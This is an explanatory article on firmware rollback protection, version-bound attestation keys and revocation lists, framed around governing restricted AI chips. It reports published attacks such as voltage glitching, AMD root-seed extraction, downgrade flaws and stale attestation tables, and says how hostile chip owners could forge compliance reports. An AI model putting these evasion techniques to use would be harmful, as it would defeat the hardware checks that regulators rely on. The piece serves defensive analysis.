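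Only the chip's permanent code can set these fuses, and only after it verifies a signed release, so an attacker who later takes over the firmware can't use up the counter by setting them all. If the power fails while the code is setting fuses, the minimum allowed version can't have dropped, and the chip sets the remaining fuses at the next start.

The specification recommends three copies of each fuse for the additional counters, and counts a step as reached if any of the three is set. This helps because a fuse that should be set is much more likely to read as unset than an unset fuse is to read as set. It also makes tampering somewhat harder, because an attacker would have to cause all three copies to be misread to lower the apparent minimum version.

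Caliptra departs from the simple rule by raising the minimum when it has verified the new firmware, without waiting to see whether that firmware works. For the additional components, the maker can still allow rollback by giving a release both a version number and a requested minimum. A release with version 10 and a requested minimum of 7 lets the owner go back to versions 7, 8 and 9. For Caliptra's own firmware, the minimum follows the release's number, so a maker who wants to keep the previous version available has to leave the number unchanged.

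A change of owner does not reset the counters. This could help with smuggled AI chips, because a chip whose minimum firmware version was raised in its first owner's data centre would still refuse the old firmware in the next owner's. But the design also includes a fuse that permanently turns off rollback protection, for companies that manage it elsewhere on the board. CHIPS Alliance tells makers never to set this fuse on production devices and recommends that the start-up code check that it is not set. A hostile owner of a governed chip who managed to set the fuse would not need to attack the counter to run old firmware.

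### Why makers put off raising the minimum

The owner can usually undo a faulty update by going back to the previous version, but not after the minimum rises. If the new release damages data or crashes under certain workloads, the maker has to write, test and sign another release with a number at least as high. A chip that can't start far enough to receive that release may be useless.

Large cloud companies are particularly unwilling to give up the ability to return to a previous firmware version, which CHIPS Alliance calls critical for them. Without it, a fault that appears only after a week of heavy use could affect thousands of machines with no quick remedy.

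Some systems therefore separate installing firmware from raising the minimum version. oneAPI's *Firmware Security Version*, part of a programming interface for graphics processors and other accelerators, has one command for reading the minimum from the fuses and another for setting it. An administrator can install new firmware, watch it for a few weeks, and then make its version the minimum, but a hostile owner can choose never to raise the minimum.

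Android phones use the same rule, but they can have two slots for system software, and the versions in them may differ. Raising the minimum to match the newer slot can make the older one unusable, even though the phone still relies on it as a spare.

Google warned owners about this in May 2025, when an update for the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 series raised the minimum allowed version of the bootloader, the program that starts Android. After the update, the spare slot still held the old bootloader. If the owner then installed a faulty version of Android in the main slot, the phone would try the spare slot, reject its bootloader, and fail to start. Google told people who installed software by hand to load the full update a second time, so that both slots had a bootloader the phone would accept. *Pixel 10’s May 2026 update prevents you from installing older Android versions* (9to5Google, 2026) reported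 that Google gave almost the same warning for the Pixel 10 a year later. Most customers would never notice the change, but developers who experiment with Android could end up with an unusable phone.

Jetson's design avoids this problem. When it has two copies of the configuration file, whether the minimum rises depends on the lower of their versions. The old copy therefore stays usable until the owner replaces it, but if the owner never does, the minimum does not rise.

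Google updates Pixel phones every month but raises this minimum much less often. According to Android Authority, Google first raised it on the Pixel 6 with the move to Android 13. Google's notices mention no further increase for that series until May 2025. An owner could go back to any bootloader released since the last increase, including ones with known flaws.

In January 2026, Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) relayed reports from enthusiasts that new software for the OnePlus 13, the OnePlus 15 and some related phones permanently set a fuse. Trying to install older software could then reportedly disable the phone, and only a new motherboard would fix it. Eight days later, Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026) reported OnePlus's reply that it had "temporarily paused"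 downgrades for security reasons and would restore them in its next routine update. Owners of disabled phones had to contact customer support.

These two accounts are hard to reconcile if the software did set a fuse, because no update can reset one. OnePlus could still keep its promise by reissuing older software with a higher security version number, preferably after fixing the flaw. It did not explain what it planned to do. The episode shows how quickly even a small group of customers can put pressure on a maker to soften the rule. A company that has bought 10,000 AI chips would have much more influence.

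### How the protection fails

The simplest failure is that the device has no counter. Google introduced its current form of rollback protection with Android Oreo, but many phones lacked it, according to XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie*. One of them, the Galaxy S9, had Samsung's own protection instead. Google made the feature compulsory only for phones launched with the next version, Android Pie, so the rule did not cover phones people already owned. A maker can add a counter to a chip it has already sold only if the chip has suitable spare memory and start-up code that will check the counter.

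By default, Nvidia's Jetson modules don't automatically increase the counter for the configuration file. The product's developer has to set a separate fuse to turn this on. Until then, the minimum version stays the same no matter how many security updates the owner installs. Because that file lists the minimums for most other components, an owner can restore an old signed list and the old software that goes with it. The default is sensible because it keeps developers from accidentally disabling a robot they are still testing. For an AI chip with usage restrictions, the maker would have to turn the increase on at the factory.

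An owner might also physically prevent the fuse from being set. Setting a fuse usually takes more power than reading one, so someone who controls the power supply could try to block the write while letting the chip otherwise run normally. No one seems to have published a case of this on a server or AI processor, though owners of games consoles have modified their boards to do it. Caliptra guards against a failed write to one of its additional counters by reading the fuse back afterwards.

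A chip that detects the failure can either run the new firmware anyway or refuse to run it. If it runs the new firmware, the owner gets the update and can still go back to the old version whenever its flaw is useful. If it refuses, the owner can keep running the old version, and is worse off only if they need something in the update. Petrie therefore wants the chip to include its stored minimum version in attestation reports, so that a regulator can check whether the minimum was increased. Reporting the firmware version alone would not be enough, because a chip can run version 5 while still accepting version 4.

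Software can also defeat the protection. In February 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-52536, in the SEV firmware on which SEV-SNP depends. The firmware didn't properly prevent changes to a lock bit, a setting meant to block later changes to something else. AMD doesn't explain in its description what the bit locked, but someone with high privileges on the machine could use the flaw to downgrade the firmware. A cloud company running the server could therefore bring back a version that its customers believed it had replaced.

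AMD found the flaw itself and released a fix for the EPYC 9005 series on 18 April 2025, almost ten months before the announcement. For the 7003 series, it released separate SEV firmware on 2 May and the full package on 4 September. Some embedded versions did not get a fix until 31 October.

A downgrade flaw is especially hard to repair because an owner may want to undo the update that fixes it. A chip running the corrected firmware is safe only if its minimum allowed version now excludes the flawed one. An owner who never installs the update can use the flaw to load even older versions, including ones the chip was supposed to reject.

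Finally, a chip can misread fuses that are correctly set. Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, tested this in public with its RP2350, a cheap processor for controlling other equipment. It offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's one-time programmable memory, then doubled the prize when nobody had succeeded after a month. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four successful attacks, all of which needed physical access. The company paid the full prize for each, or $80,000 altogether.

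The attack most relevant to counters came from Aedan Cullen, who disturbed the power supply while the chip was reading its security settings. The chip read the wrong values and started with its debugging access open, although the settings stored in memory had not changed. Hextree, a security firm hired by Raspberry Pi, also corrupted values as the chip read them, using electromagnetic pulses that did not trigger the chip's tampering detectors. *Security through Transparency*, a joint paper by Muench, Cullen, other contestants and Hextree's Thomas Roth, stresses that these attacks worked despite hardware added specifically to resist them.

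None of the published attacks targeted a version counter. But a chip reads its minimum version in much the same way as its other settings, and a reading that was too low would let old firmware start.

Misreading leaves the fuses unchanged, so the attacker has to disturb each chip again every time it restarts, which gives the defender an advantage that the other failures don't. Petrie expects physical attacks of this general kind to need expensive equipment and to be difficult to apply reliably to thousands of AI chips. That seems reasonable for attacks that involve grinding open the chip's package, as one of the winners did to use a laser. It is less reassuring for attacks through the power supply, since an owner with thousands of identical boards might be able to build the same small circuit into each. Raspberry Pi concluded from the contest that it had overrated its detectors and overestimated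 the cost of laser attacks.

Raspberry Pi had no fix for existing chips against Cullen's attack when it published the results, and expected to correct the problem in a later version of the silicon. A maker in this position can keep releasing sound firmware and raising the minimum version, but an attacker willing to repeat the attack at every boot can still try to run the old firmware.

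## Version-bound keys: proving that a chip has been repaired

An anti-rollback counter can prevent a chip from running old firmware, but nobody can check the counter remotely. A bank that rents a server has to rely on the chip's attestation report, which is useful only if a chip running flawed firmware can't sign a report that names the repaired version. How the chip gets its signing key determines whether it can sign such a false report.

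### Why a fixed key is not enough

Each of AMD's first EPYC server processors, code-named Naples, had a single permanent signing key, and AMD issued a certificate for it. The chip derived the key from its fused secret alone, so the key was the same whatever firmware version was running. The firmware reported its own version, so anyone who controlled the firmware could make it report whatever version a customer wanted to see.

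In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) exploited a flaw in how the security processor checked signatures. It let them run their own code on the processor and copy the signing keys of three EPYC chips. As proof, they signed the paper's title with one of the keys, so that anyone could check the signature against AMD's certificate.

AMD had already released firmware without the flaw, but Naples had no anti-rollback protection, so the owner of a repaired server could put the old firmware back and extract the key. Reinstalling the repaired firmware did not change the key, and AMD's certificate for it stayed valid, so the owner could still sign a report for any firmware version, on any machine.

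With one stolen key, a cloud company could therefore run a customer's virtual machine on hardware with no memory encryption, and every check the customer made would succeed. A dishonest administrator could also use the key to pose as the destination for a virtual machine that was moving between servers and decrypt it, even if it had been running on a fully repaired chip. Buhren and colleagues also noted a commercial motive for faking encryption. Encryption stops a provider from keeping a single shared copy of memory pages that are identical across customers, so a provider that faked it could fit more customers on each server while still charging extra for the protection.

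AMD told the researchers that it could retire its firmware-signing key with an update that changes the fuses. They examined ten firmware images from five board makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Retiring the signing key would not have been enough, because any copies of the chips' own keys would have stayed valid.

Buhren and colleagues proposed mixing the firmware version into the signing key. The boot ROM would combine the fused secret with the version number of the next program, pass only the result to that program, and block access to the secret. That program would do the same for the one after it. A chip would have a different signing key for every combination of versions. A customer who insisted on the repaired version would ask AMD for the matching certificate, and a signature made with a key stolen from the flawed version would fail verification against it.

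### AMD's hash chain

AMD introduced version-bound keys with SEV-SNP on its third-generation EPYC processors, code-named Milan. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021) analysed the firmware and worked out how the chip makes these keys.

The scheme relies on a hash function being one-way. Computing a fingerprint is fast, but nobody knows a practical way to get from the fingerprint back to the data. Call the function H. The chain starts from a root seed, S(255), which the boot ROM obtains from the fuses and which differs from chip to chip. Each lower seed is the hash of the one above it:

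S(i − 1) = H(S(i))

The version number here is that of the bootloader, the first replaceable program that the security processor runs. The boot ROM takes the root seed and applies H to it 255 − *v* times to get the seed for version *v*.

| Bootloader version | Hashes applied to the root seed | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 0 | S(255) |
| 8 | 247 | S(8) |
| 7 | 248 | S(7), which equals H(S(8)) |
| 0 | 255 | S(0) |

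When the boot ROM starts version 8, it puts eight zero bytes in front of S(8), hashes the result, and passes on that hash instead of S(8) itself. The later firmware computes the signing key from the hash. The boot ROM also passes on S(7). Version 7 gets the corresponding pair, the hash of the zero-padded S(7) and S(6) itself.

Suppose an attacker takes over version 7 and copies everything it received. To sign as version 8, the attacker needs the padded hash of S(8), and therefore S(8). But the attacker has only values computed from S(7), which is itself a hash of S(8), so recovering S(8) would mean reversing H. Version 8 can compute the value that version 7 would have received, because it has S(7) and can pad and hash it.

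AMD wanted new firmware to be able to sign as an older version. For compatibility, SEV-SNP lets a server's operator report a lower version than the one running, but never a higher one. This is harmless because an attacker gains nothing by making a repaired chip look unrepaired. If someone later breaks version 8, the maker can release version 9 and the same protection applies again. The 2019 proposal, as described, would have given each version an unrelated key, so new firmware could not have signed as an older version.

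The chip repeats the procedure for its other updatable components, including the SEV firmware and the microcode, each with its own number from 0 to 255. The zero bytes separate these chains. If two components shared one chain without this padding, bootloader 8 with SEV firmware 5 would need 247 + 250 = 497 hashes, and bootloader 7 with SEV firmware 6 would need 248 + 249 = 497. Both pairs would produce the same key, so a flawed bootloader could pass for the repaired one.

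A customer checks a report in four steps:

1. Read the chip's identity and the version numbers in the report.
2. Ask AMD's key server for the certificate that belongs to that chip with those versions.
3. Check the report's signature against the certificate.
4. Compare every version number with the minimum for that component.

Someone who controls an old bootloader can choose the version numbers of the components that start after it, and can produce a valid key for an old bootloader with microcode version 255. A high version number for a later component therefore can't make up for a low bootloader version.

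Unlike an anti-rollback counter, the chain doesn't use up fuses, because the boot ROM reads the version from the signed firmware each time the chip starts. The version numbers can increase 255 times, enough for 21 years of monthly security releases.

The chain also doesn't stop the chip from running old firmware. A chip can sign a report as version 8 in the morning and restart with version 7 in the afternoon. This doesn't help someone attack the bank, because the report can include the fingerprint of a key that the bank's virtual machine has just created, and a restart ends that virtual machine. But a regulator who collected one report a day from an AI chip would learn little about which firmware the chip ran between reports. The regulator would also need the chip to have an anti-rollback counter and to include the stored minimum version in its reports, as Petrie proposes.

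### Attacks on the root seed

This scheme depends on the root seed staying inside the boot ROM. Anyone who obtains the seed can compute the chip's key for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet written. A firmware update can't fix a leak, because the seed is in the fuses.

In 2021, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues obtained a chip's keys by briefly lowering the voltage of its security processor while the boot ROM was starting. The design relied on the ROM to correctly compare the public key in the firmware package with a stored fingerprint. The voltage drop occasionally made this comparison give the wrong answer, so the ROM accepted the researchers' own key. They could then sign their own firmware and give it any version number. They chose 255, for which the ROM applies no hashes before padding, and the values it supplied were enough to compute every key the chip would ever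 have.

The attack worked on all three EPYC generations then on sale, Zen 1 to Zen 3. The equipment cost about $42, and once the researchers had found the right settings for a processor, the average time to a successful attack ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Preparing the Zen 3 machine took less than four hours. Only the Zen 3 chip had version-bound keys, and the researchers computed all of them. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, the conference talk on the same work, Buhren and Jacob (2021) listed the mitigations as "none", though they thought later processors might include some.

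This attack requires access to the inside of a server, and AMD excludes such attacks from those SEV-SNP is meant to resist. However, the attacker needs physical access to only one chip, perhaps one bought for the purpose, and can then use its keys to deceive customers whose virtual machines are on other servers.

Five years later, Shen and Qin (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026) combined three weaknesses in the design to extract the root seed of Milan processors using software alone.

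Milan's boot ROM could decrypt firmware before running it, but the signature covered only the encrypted file. Anyone who could alter the decryption key could therefore change the decrypted code and leave the signature valid. The only protection for the decryption key relied on another key that was the same in every Milan chip. AMD disclosed this flaw in 2021 with almost no detail, and nobody can correct it in chips already made. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors close the gap by also checking a fingerprint of the decrypted code.

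In 2021, AMD responded to the flaw by no longer shipping encrypted firmware and by raising the bootloader's version number. But Milan has no counter to enforce the new number, so an owner can still roll back to an old, encrypted release and exploit the flaw.

**Firmware could still set fuses that it could not read.** After using the root seed, the boot ROM blocks all reading of the chip's fuses until the power goes off, but it did not block the separate circuit that sets them. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this. First, Milan has undocumented fuses that can hold the fingerprint of an alternative public key. If a fingerprint is present, the boot ROM trusts that key instead of AMD's. By putting their own key's fingerprint there, they could sign firmware as version 255, as in the 2021 attack. Second, they could work out the seed directly by changing the chip's fuses and observing how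 its keys changed. AMD had designed an error check that could have detected such changes, but had left it switched off.

AMD's 2021 fix held until the fuse weakness became known. An attacker could run code on any Milan chip by going back to the old bootloader, but the boot ROM then released only the values for that bootloader's low version number. Reports signed with the resulting keys would fail a customer's minimum version check. Shen and Qin judged the fix cryptographically effective. It is probably the best evidence that version-bound keys work, because they protected customers for more than four years from a permanent flaw that owners could exploit at any time. The attackers got around the key chain by taking the seed, without breaking the chain itself.

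Shen and Qin reported the boot ROM attack to AMD on 6 January 2026 and the fuse attack on 8 April. On 29 April AMD replied that its expert did not believe the fuse attack required action, because an attacker would first have to use the boot ROM attack, which relied on a flaw already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls the boot ROM attack a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on modern firmware. It does not mention the extraction of the root seed.

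That answer is reasonable for an owner who keeps the modern firmware but poor for a cloud customer. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from the server's owner, who can reinstall the old firmware, take the seed, and return to the new version. The 2021 fix made going back harmless by giving old firmware the wrong keys, but the extracted seed removes that protection. A forged report from a Milan chip can now have a valid signature and a current version number. Some cloud companies sign reports with their own keys, but these are no safer because the chip's version-bound key protects them when they are sent to the chip.

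AMD's advice on its Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors has a similar limit. According to Shen and Qin, these processors share the flawed boot ROM and have no version-bound keys. AMD recommends preventing unauthorised changes to the memory that holds the firmware, which protects an owner from others but doesn't stop the owner from making the changes.

The software attack is much easier to repeat across a fleet than the 2021 attack. Each chip has its own root seed, so if a verifier requires a separate report from each of 10,000 chips, the attacker has to extract 10,000 seeds. With the 2021 attack, that would have meant soldering wires to 10,000 circuit boards. With the software attack, an owner could start the extraction on thousands of Milan servers at once, for little more than the cost of the machine time. AMD could revoke the certificates of chips whose seeds it knew to be stolen,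 but it cannot identify those chips from a competent forgery.

### Keys that depend on the firmware itself

Both the 2021 attack and one of the two fuse attacks worked because AMD's chain depends on a number in the firmware's header. Whoever gets firmware past the boot ROM can choose the number. The Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE, a standard from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, removes that choice. In a DICE chip, the boot ROM measures the next program by computing a fingerprint of its code, and combines this with the chip's secret. In simplified form:

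key = H(secret, fingerprint of the firmware)

An attacker who gets altered firmware to run will receive a key, but it will differ from the key of every genuine release, and the maker will not have certified it. Shen and Qin suggest a scheme like this as one remedy for AMD.

| | Hash chain | DICE |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the key | The version number in the firmware's header | The exact code of the firmware |
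| The maker fixes a minor bug | The key can stay the same | The key changes |
| New firmware needs an old key | It can compute it | It cannot |
| The boot ROM accepts an attacker's firmware | The attacker can claim the highest version and get every key | The attacker gets a key that matches no genuine release |
| An attacker obtains the root secret | All keys are lost | All keys are lost |

DICE is less convenient than AMD's scheme. A maker can't have several releases share a key by publishing them under one security version number, and the operator can't report an older version. The verifier also has to track the fingerprint of every acceptable release, whereas AMD's customers need only a minimum version number for each component. Data that a chip encrypted under the old firmware's key becomes unreadable after an update unless the designers provide a way to carry it over.

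The hash chain avoids these problems by relying on the boot ROM to admit only genuine firmware. This is risky for a governed AI chip, whose owner may spend months trying to get other firmware accepted. Such a chip also has little need to report an older version than the one it runs. DICE therefore seems the better fit. However, an attacker who can disturb the boot ROM might try to make it record a false fingerprint, and the direct extraction of Milan's seed would have defeated a DICE design just as completely.

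Shen and Qin also suggest a compromise in which the chip's signing keys are computed partly from the public key that verified the firmware. All releases signed by the maker would still belong to one chain, but firmware signed with anyone else's key would belong to a different one. This would stop an attacker from benefiting from the alternative-key fuses, and probably from the voltage attack as well. To protect the seed, they want error checks that are always on and hardware that blocks any later change to the seed's fuses. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues thought circuits that detect sudden voltage changes were promising, but warned that some disturbances might escape a given detector and that an attacker could cause similar faults with electromagnetic pulses.

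### Intel's recovery procedure

Intel had version-bound keys well before AMD. *TEE*, a talk by an Intel engineer in December 2016 (Anati, 2016), described how SGX used them. Each component that SGX depends on has its own security version number. When an update changes that number, the chip uses a one-way function to compute new keys from its root key and the new number. Old firmware can't compute the new keys, but repaired firmware can still compute the old ones, so programs can still read data they encrypted before the update.

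After a firmware update, an SGX chip under this scheme also had to register a new signing key with Intel's server. An owner who kept the chip offline could install the update but could not prove to anyone else that the chip had been updated.

A version-bound key proves which versions a chip is running, but not whether they are safe, because someone may find a flaw in them years after their release. To judge their safety, verifiers need Intel's signed tables of acceptable version numbers for each type of processor. One entry for a Xeon server processor contains 17 version numbers. In a Trusted Computing Base Recovery, Intel releases repaired components, raises their version numbers, and publishes a new table.

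The verifier checks the signature on a chip's report, looks up the version numbers it lists in the table, and finds a status such as "up to date" or "out of date". Intel recommends also checking how old the chip's configuration is and which security advisories apply to it. A customer might accept a chip that is one month behind on updates but reject one with a flaw that exposes keys.

A repaired chip may not be able to prove its repair immediately. Intel says an operating system can load some microcode fixes while the machine runs, and these protect it at once. Other fixes appear in the machine's attestation reports only after the owner installs a new BIOS containing the microcode. For certain SGX fixes, the owner can avoid a restart by shutting down all protected programs and having the chip update its version number. AMD likewise told owners that they had to update the BIOS and restart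 before customers could confirm the EntrySign fix in a report.

### How the Downfall recovery unfolded

Daniel Moghimi, a Google researcher, discovered a flaw known as Downfall in many Intel processors. It let a program with no special rights steal data and keys belonging to other users of the same machine, and it exposed the keys that SGX programs use to encrypt their stored data. Intel and Moghimi kept the flaw secret for nearly twelve months, during which nobody outside could tell whether someone else had found it too.

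The flaw became public on 8 August 2023. A new table was available the same day to anyone who requested the "early" version, so careful verifiers could immediately start rejecting chips without the new microcode. Verifiers responding to a similar flaw the year before had no such option. Intel scheduled general enforcement for later in 2023, when its own attestation service would start applying the new requirements to every report it checked.

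For those months, whether a vulnerable chip passed depended on which table the verifier used, and a verifier that wanted the new table could get the old one by mistake. Intel's server identified each processor type by a code of digits and letters, and users noticed that typing the letters in capitals could return the old table, while lowercase letters returned the new one. Both tables had valid signatures, so checking the signature would not have revealed the mistake.

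### Which table is current

For each of the three latest recoveries Intel lists, there are twelve months between the early table and the default one. After Downfall, users of Intel's attestation service had less than five months.

| Recovery | Early table | Default table |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

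In an advisory on some Xeon 6 processors, Intel says that it plans a further recovery for a flaw outside these three rounds.

Because new recoveries start before earlier ones reach the default table, a verifier may have more than two tables to choose from. In September 2025, the early option returned the table for recovery 20, while the default table was still older than recovery 19. A company that had installed the fixes for recovery 19 but was still waiting for a new BIOS for recovery 20 would have wanted the table for recovery 19, which Intel lets users request by number.

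In SGX's older scheme, an Intel server checked each report, so Intel decided when unrepaired chips would start to fail verification. Verifiers can now hold the tables themselves and set their own deadline. In one approach Intel describes, a data centre operator keeps a copy of the existing table, updates its machines as time allows, and then downloads the new table. The copy's expiry date limits the delay.

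This is convenient when the operator is honest. But if the verifier relies on the operator's copy, a hostile operator can keep supplying an old table that still lists its flawed firmware as up to date. This is the same rollback problem, with a signed table instead of signed firmware. The verifier can avoid it by downloading the table directly from Intel and checking the recovery number in it. A regulator of AI chips would have to do the same, and should not let the owners it is checking choose their own grace period.

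A table can also be too strict. In mid-May 2025, Intel's early table for recovery 19 began to require a new BIOS on several types of processor that only needed microcode loaded from the operating system. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, the Intel moderator Scott_R_Intel attributed this to an oversight and announced a correction for 8 August. For about twelve weeks, owners who had repaired their machines properly could not get the best result from a verifier using that table. If a usage licence for an AI chip depended on such a result, a similar mistake could stop thousands of compliant chips.

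Intel's verification library, which reads the tables, has also had a problem. From recovery 18 on, it could leave out some of the advisories that applied to a machine's TDX module. The "up to date" or "out of date" status was still correct, but a customer who relied on the list of advisories might have accepted a chip with a flaw they meant to exclude. Intel released a fix in late 2025.

The tables also determine when an old processor can no longer pass verification. According to Intel, from the first recovery after a product's servicing lifetime ends, the new table gives no positive result for that product, whatever firmware it runs. A verifier who follows the table will reject even a chip with every available update, and its owner will have to replace the hardware to pass.

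## Revocation lists: withdrawing trust from keys, devices and firmware

Raising the minimum version in Intel's tables does not block a key that an attacker copied from a fully updated chip, because reports signed with that key contain an acceptable version, as do reports from uncompromised chips of the same type. To reject only the stolen key, a verifier must identify it using a revocation list, a signed file in which the maker names the keys, devices or firmware versions it no longer trusts.

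### What a maker can revoke

| What the entry revokes | Who has to check the list | How the checker gets a current list | Who suffers if the entry is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device's key | The customer or server dealing with the device | By downloading it | One owner |
| A key shared by a batch of devices | The customer or server dealing with the device | By downloading it | Every owner in the batch |
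| A firmware version | The machine's start-up code, or a remote verifier | The owner installs an update, or the verifier downloads a new table | Anyone who still needs that version, for example on a recovery disc |
| A firmware-signing key | The machine's start-up code | The owner installs an update | Everyone running anything signed with the key |

A revocation list has no effect on the revoked chip itself, which computes as fast as before. Revocation works only where another party, or a component the owner can't bypass, checks the list and rejects the revoked item. A cloud company whose server key is on the list will lose customers who check attestation reports, but a laboratory that trains models on its own chips in its own building has no such customers and loses nothing.

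A hostile owner can try to stop a new revocation list from reaching the start-up code on their own machine, but does not control a remote verifier.

An old revocation list still has a valid signature, so issuers add an expiry date. If lists last 30 days, a verifier that downloaded one just before a key was added could keep accepting that key for a month. If they last an hour, a short fault at the issuer would leave every verifier without a valid list. Each verifier would then have to either reject honest devices or accept every device without checking for revocation. If a verifier accepts devices without a valid list, an attacker who can block its connection can get a revoked key accepted.

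Revoking a firmware-signing key takes the most preparation. A talk at LABScon (2025) listed leaked private keys among the ways to defeat start-up checks on PCs, giving PKfail as an example. After such a leak, the maker has to re-sign its good software with a new key and get it installed before the machines stop trusting the old key. Otherwise, the machines won't start.

### Broadcast encryption

A disc player may never connect to a network, so its maker can't send it a revocation list or a shutdown command. A film's publisher can still lock it out of new discs by using broadcast encryption, which encrypts each disc so that a million players can read it but a thousand revoked ones can't. The publisher enforces the revocation when it encrypts the disc, and the other players need no update.

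*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) gave an efficient way to revoke players that have only their factory-installed keys and the disc being played. The publisher encrypts the film once, with a key chosen for that disc. It then puts several encrypted copies of the disc key at the start of the disc, each readable by one group of players. Together the groups must include every player except the revoked ones.

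The players are arranged like the entrants in a knockout tournament, in pairs, then fours, then eights, up to the whole population. In the simpler of the paper's two methods, called complete subtree, each of these branches has its own key, and a player holds the keys of the branches it belongs to. The better method, called subset difference, uses groups of the form "everyone in this branch except those in that smaller branch". With eight players, the groups look like this:

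| Revoked players | Complete subtree | Subset difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–2, 4, 5–8 | 1–8 except 3 |
| 3 and 6 | 1–2, 4, 5, 7–8 | 1–4 except 3, 5–8 except 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 2, 4, 5–8 | 1–2 except 1, 3–4 except 3, 1–8 except 1–4 |

For *r* revoked players, subset difference needs at most 2*r* − 1 groups. The lines from the revoked players up to the top of the tree join at *r* − 1 points. Each revoked player and each joining point accounts for at most one group, on the stretch of line above it, so the total is at most *r* + (*r* − 1).

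With a million players, each player belongs to millions of these groups, too many for it to store a separate key for each. Naor and colleagues therefore compute the keys with a one-way function, much as AMD's hash chain does for firmware versions. From the secret value at one point in the tree, a player can compute the values below it but not those above. Each player receives the values for the branches just beside its own path. From these it can compute the key for "everyone except this branch" for any branch it is outside, but not for a branch that contains it.

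A player needs one value for each level of every branch that contains it. With *N* players there are log₂ *N* levels, so it stores 1 + 2 + … + log₂ *N* values, plus one key for discs from which nobody is excluded:

stored keys = ½(log₂ *N*)² + ½ log₂ *N* + 1

For *N* = 2²⁰ (1,048,576) players, this gives 200 + 10 + 1 = 211 keys. If the publisher revokes 1,000 players and each key takes 16 bytes, the methods compare as follows.

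| Method | Encrypted keys on each disc | Space on the disc | Keys stored in each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy for every good player | 1,047,576 | 16.8 MB | 1 |
| Complete subtree | At most about 10,000 | 160 kB | 21 |
| Subset difference | At most 1,999 | 32 kB | 211 |

Each copy needs a label showing which group it is for, which adds a few bytes. In simulations, the subset difference method needed only about 1.25 keys per revoked player on average, which would be 20 kB here. The 211 keys stored in each player take up less than 3.5 kB, and revoked players can't read the disc even if someone combines all the keys stored in them.

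Unlike subset difference, the system used for DVD Audio at the time could lock out innocent players by accident, with a probability that rose as the publisher revoked more devices. It could also revoke only about 10,000 devices in the 3 MB set aside on each disc, against 250,000 for subset difference under the same assumptions. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar, in *An Analysis of the Naor-Naor-Lotspiech Subset Difference Algorithm*, call subset difference the most popular form of broadcast encryption because AACS, a protection standard for video discs, adopted it. People continued to extract keys from players after AACS adopted the method.

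The publisher has to know which keys have leaked before it can revoke them. Naor and colleagues described a way to find out from a pirate player without opening it. The publisher tests the player with specially prepared messages and narrows down whose keys it contains. If the attacker keeps the keys private and releases only copied films, the publisher has no pirate player to test.

A class break makes this worse, because an attacker can replace each revoked key cheaply, for $50 in the earlier example. The publisher could instead revoke every player of that model, including those of innocent owners. This takes no more space on the disc than revoking a single player if all the units are in one branch of the tree.

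The same method could deliver a usage licence to every AI chip in a fleet except the revoked ones. This would work only if chips without a licence stopped running.

### Secure Boot and its forbidden list

Secure Boot is the PC's version of signed start-up. Before the UEFI firmware runs a boot loader, the program that starts the operating system, it checks the boot loader against two databases stored on the machine. One lists allowed certificates and program fingerprints, and the other lists forbidden ones. The boot loader runs only if it matches an entry in the first and none in the second. Most PCs leave the factory with Microsoft's certificates in the allowed list, so a boot loader that Microsoft has signed will run on nearly all of them.

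The forbidden list normally has about 32 kB of space. In 2020, researchers disclosed a flaw called BootHole in GRUB, a boot loader used by most versions of Linux. Revoking the affected programs took 150 fingerprints and three certificates, or about 10 kB. It took so many fingerprints because every Linux distributor builds its own copy of GRUB, and every build has a different fingerprint. With earlier entries, the list could reach almost 15 kB, so two more events of that size would overflow it.

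Linux developers and Microsoft responded with Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which, like an anti-rollback counter, rejects versions below a set minimum. Each program carries its name and a generation number, and the machine keeps the minimum generation for each name in ordinary rewritable storage. One update can block every version of GRUB below a given generation, as the developer Matthew Garrett explains on the blog mjg59.

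A mistake or unexpected effect in such an update can harm users who did nothing wrong. Microsoft used SBAT in 2024 to block old versions of GRUB that malware could exploit. Burmashev (2024), in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions*, noted that some updates that year caused start-up failures on computers with two operating systems.

SBAT also depends on the program doing the check. On Linux machines this is the shim, a small boot loader signed by Microsoft that checks the distributor's own software. Shims older than version 15.3 predate SBAT and ignore it. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) described eleven such shims whose Microsoft signatures were still valid. An attacker could copy one onto any PC that trusted Microsoft's certificate for third-party software, whatever its operating system, and use it to start an old GRUB that SBAT was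 meant to block.

ESET reported the shims on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft added their fingerprints to the forbidden list on 9 June, 113 days later. There may be more such shims. Developers have reviewed new ones in public since 2017, but according to ESET, nobody can reliably say how many from before then remain trusted. A maker of AI chips can avoid this problem by keeping a complete record of everything it signs and building the version check into the chip's first release.

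### BlackLotus, fixed but not revoked

BlackLotus is malware that takes control of a PC before Windows starts. It exploited Baton Drop, a flaw in the Windows boot loader that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. Microsoft did not put the flawed boot loaders on the forbidden list, so the malware could replace the repaired version with a flawed copy it brought with it. ESET (2023) confirmed in March that this worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines with Secure Boot turned on, and called it the first publicly known use of the flaw by attackers. Attackers need administrator rights or physical access to install the malware.

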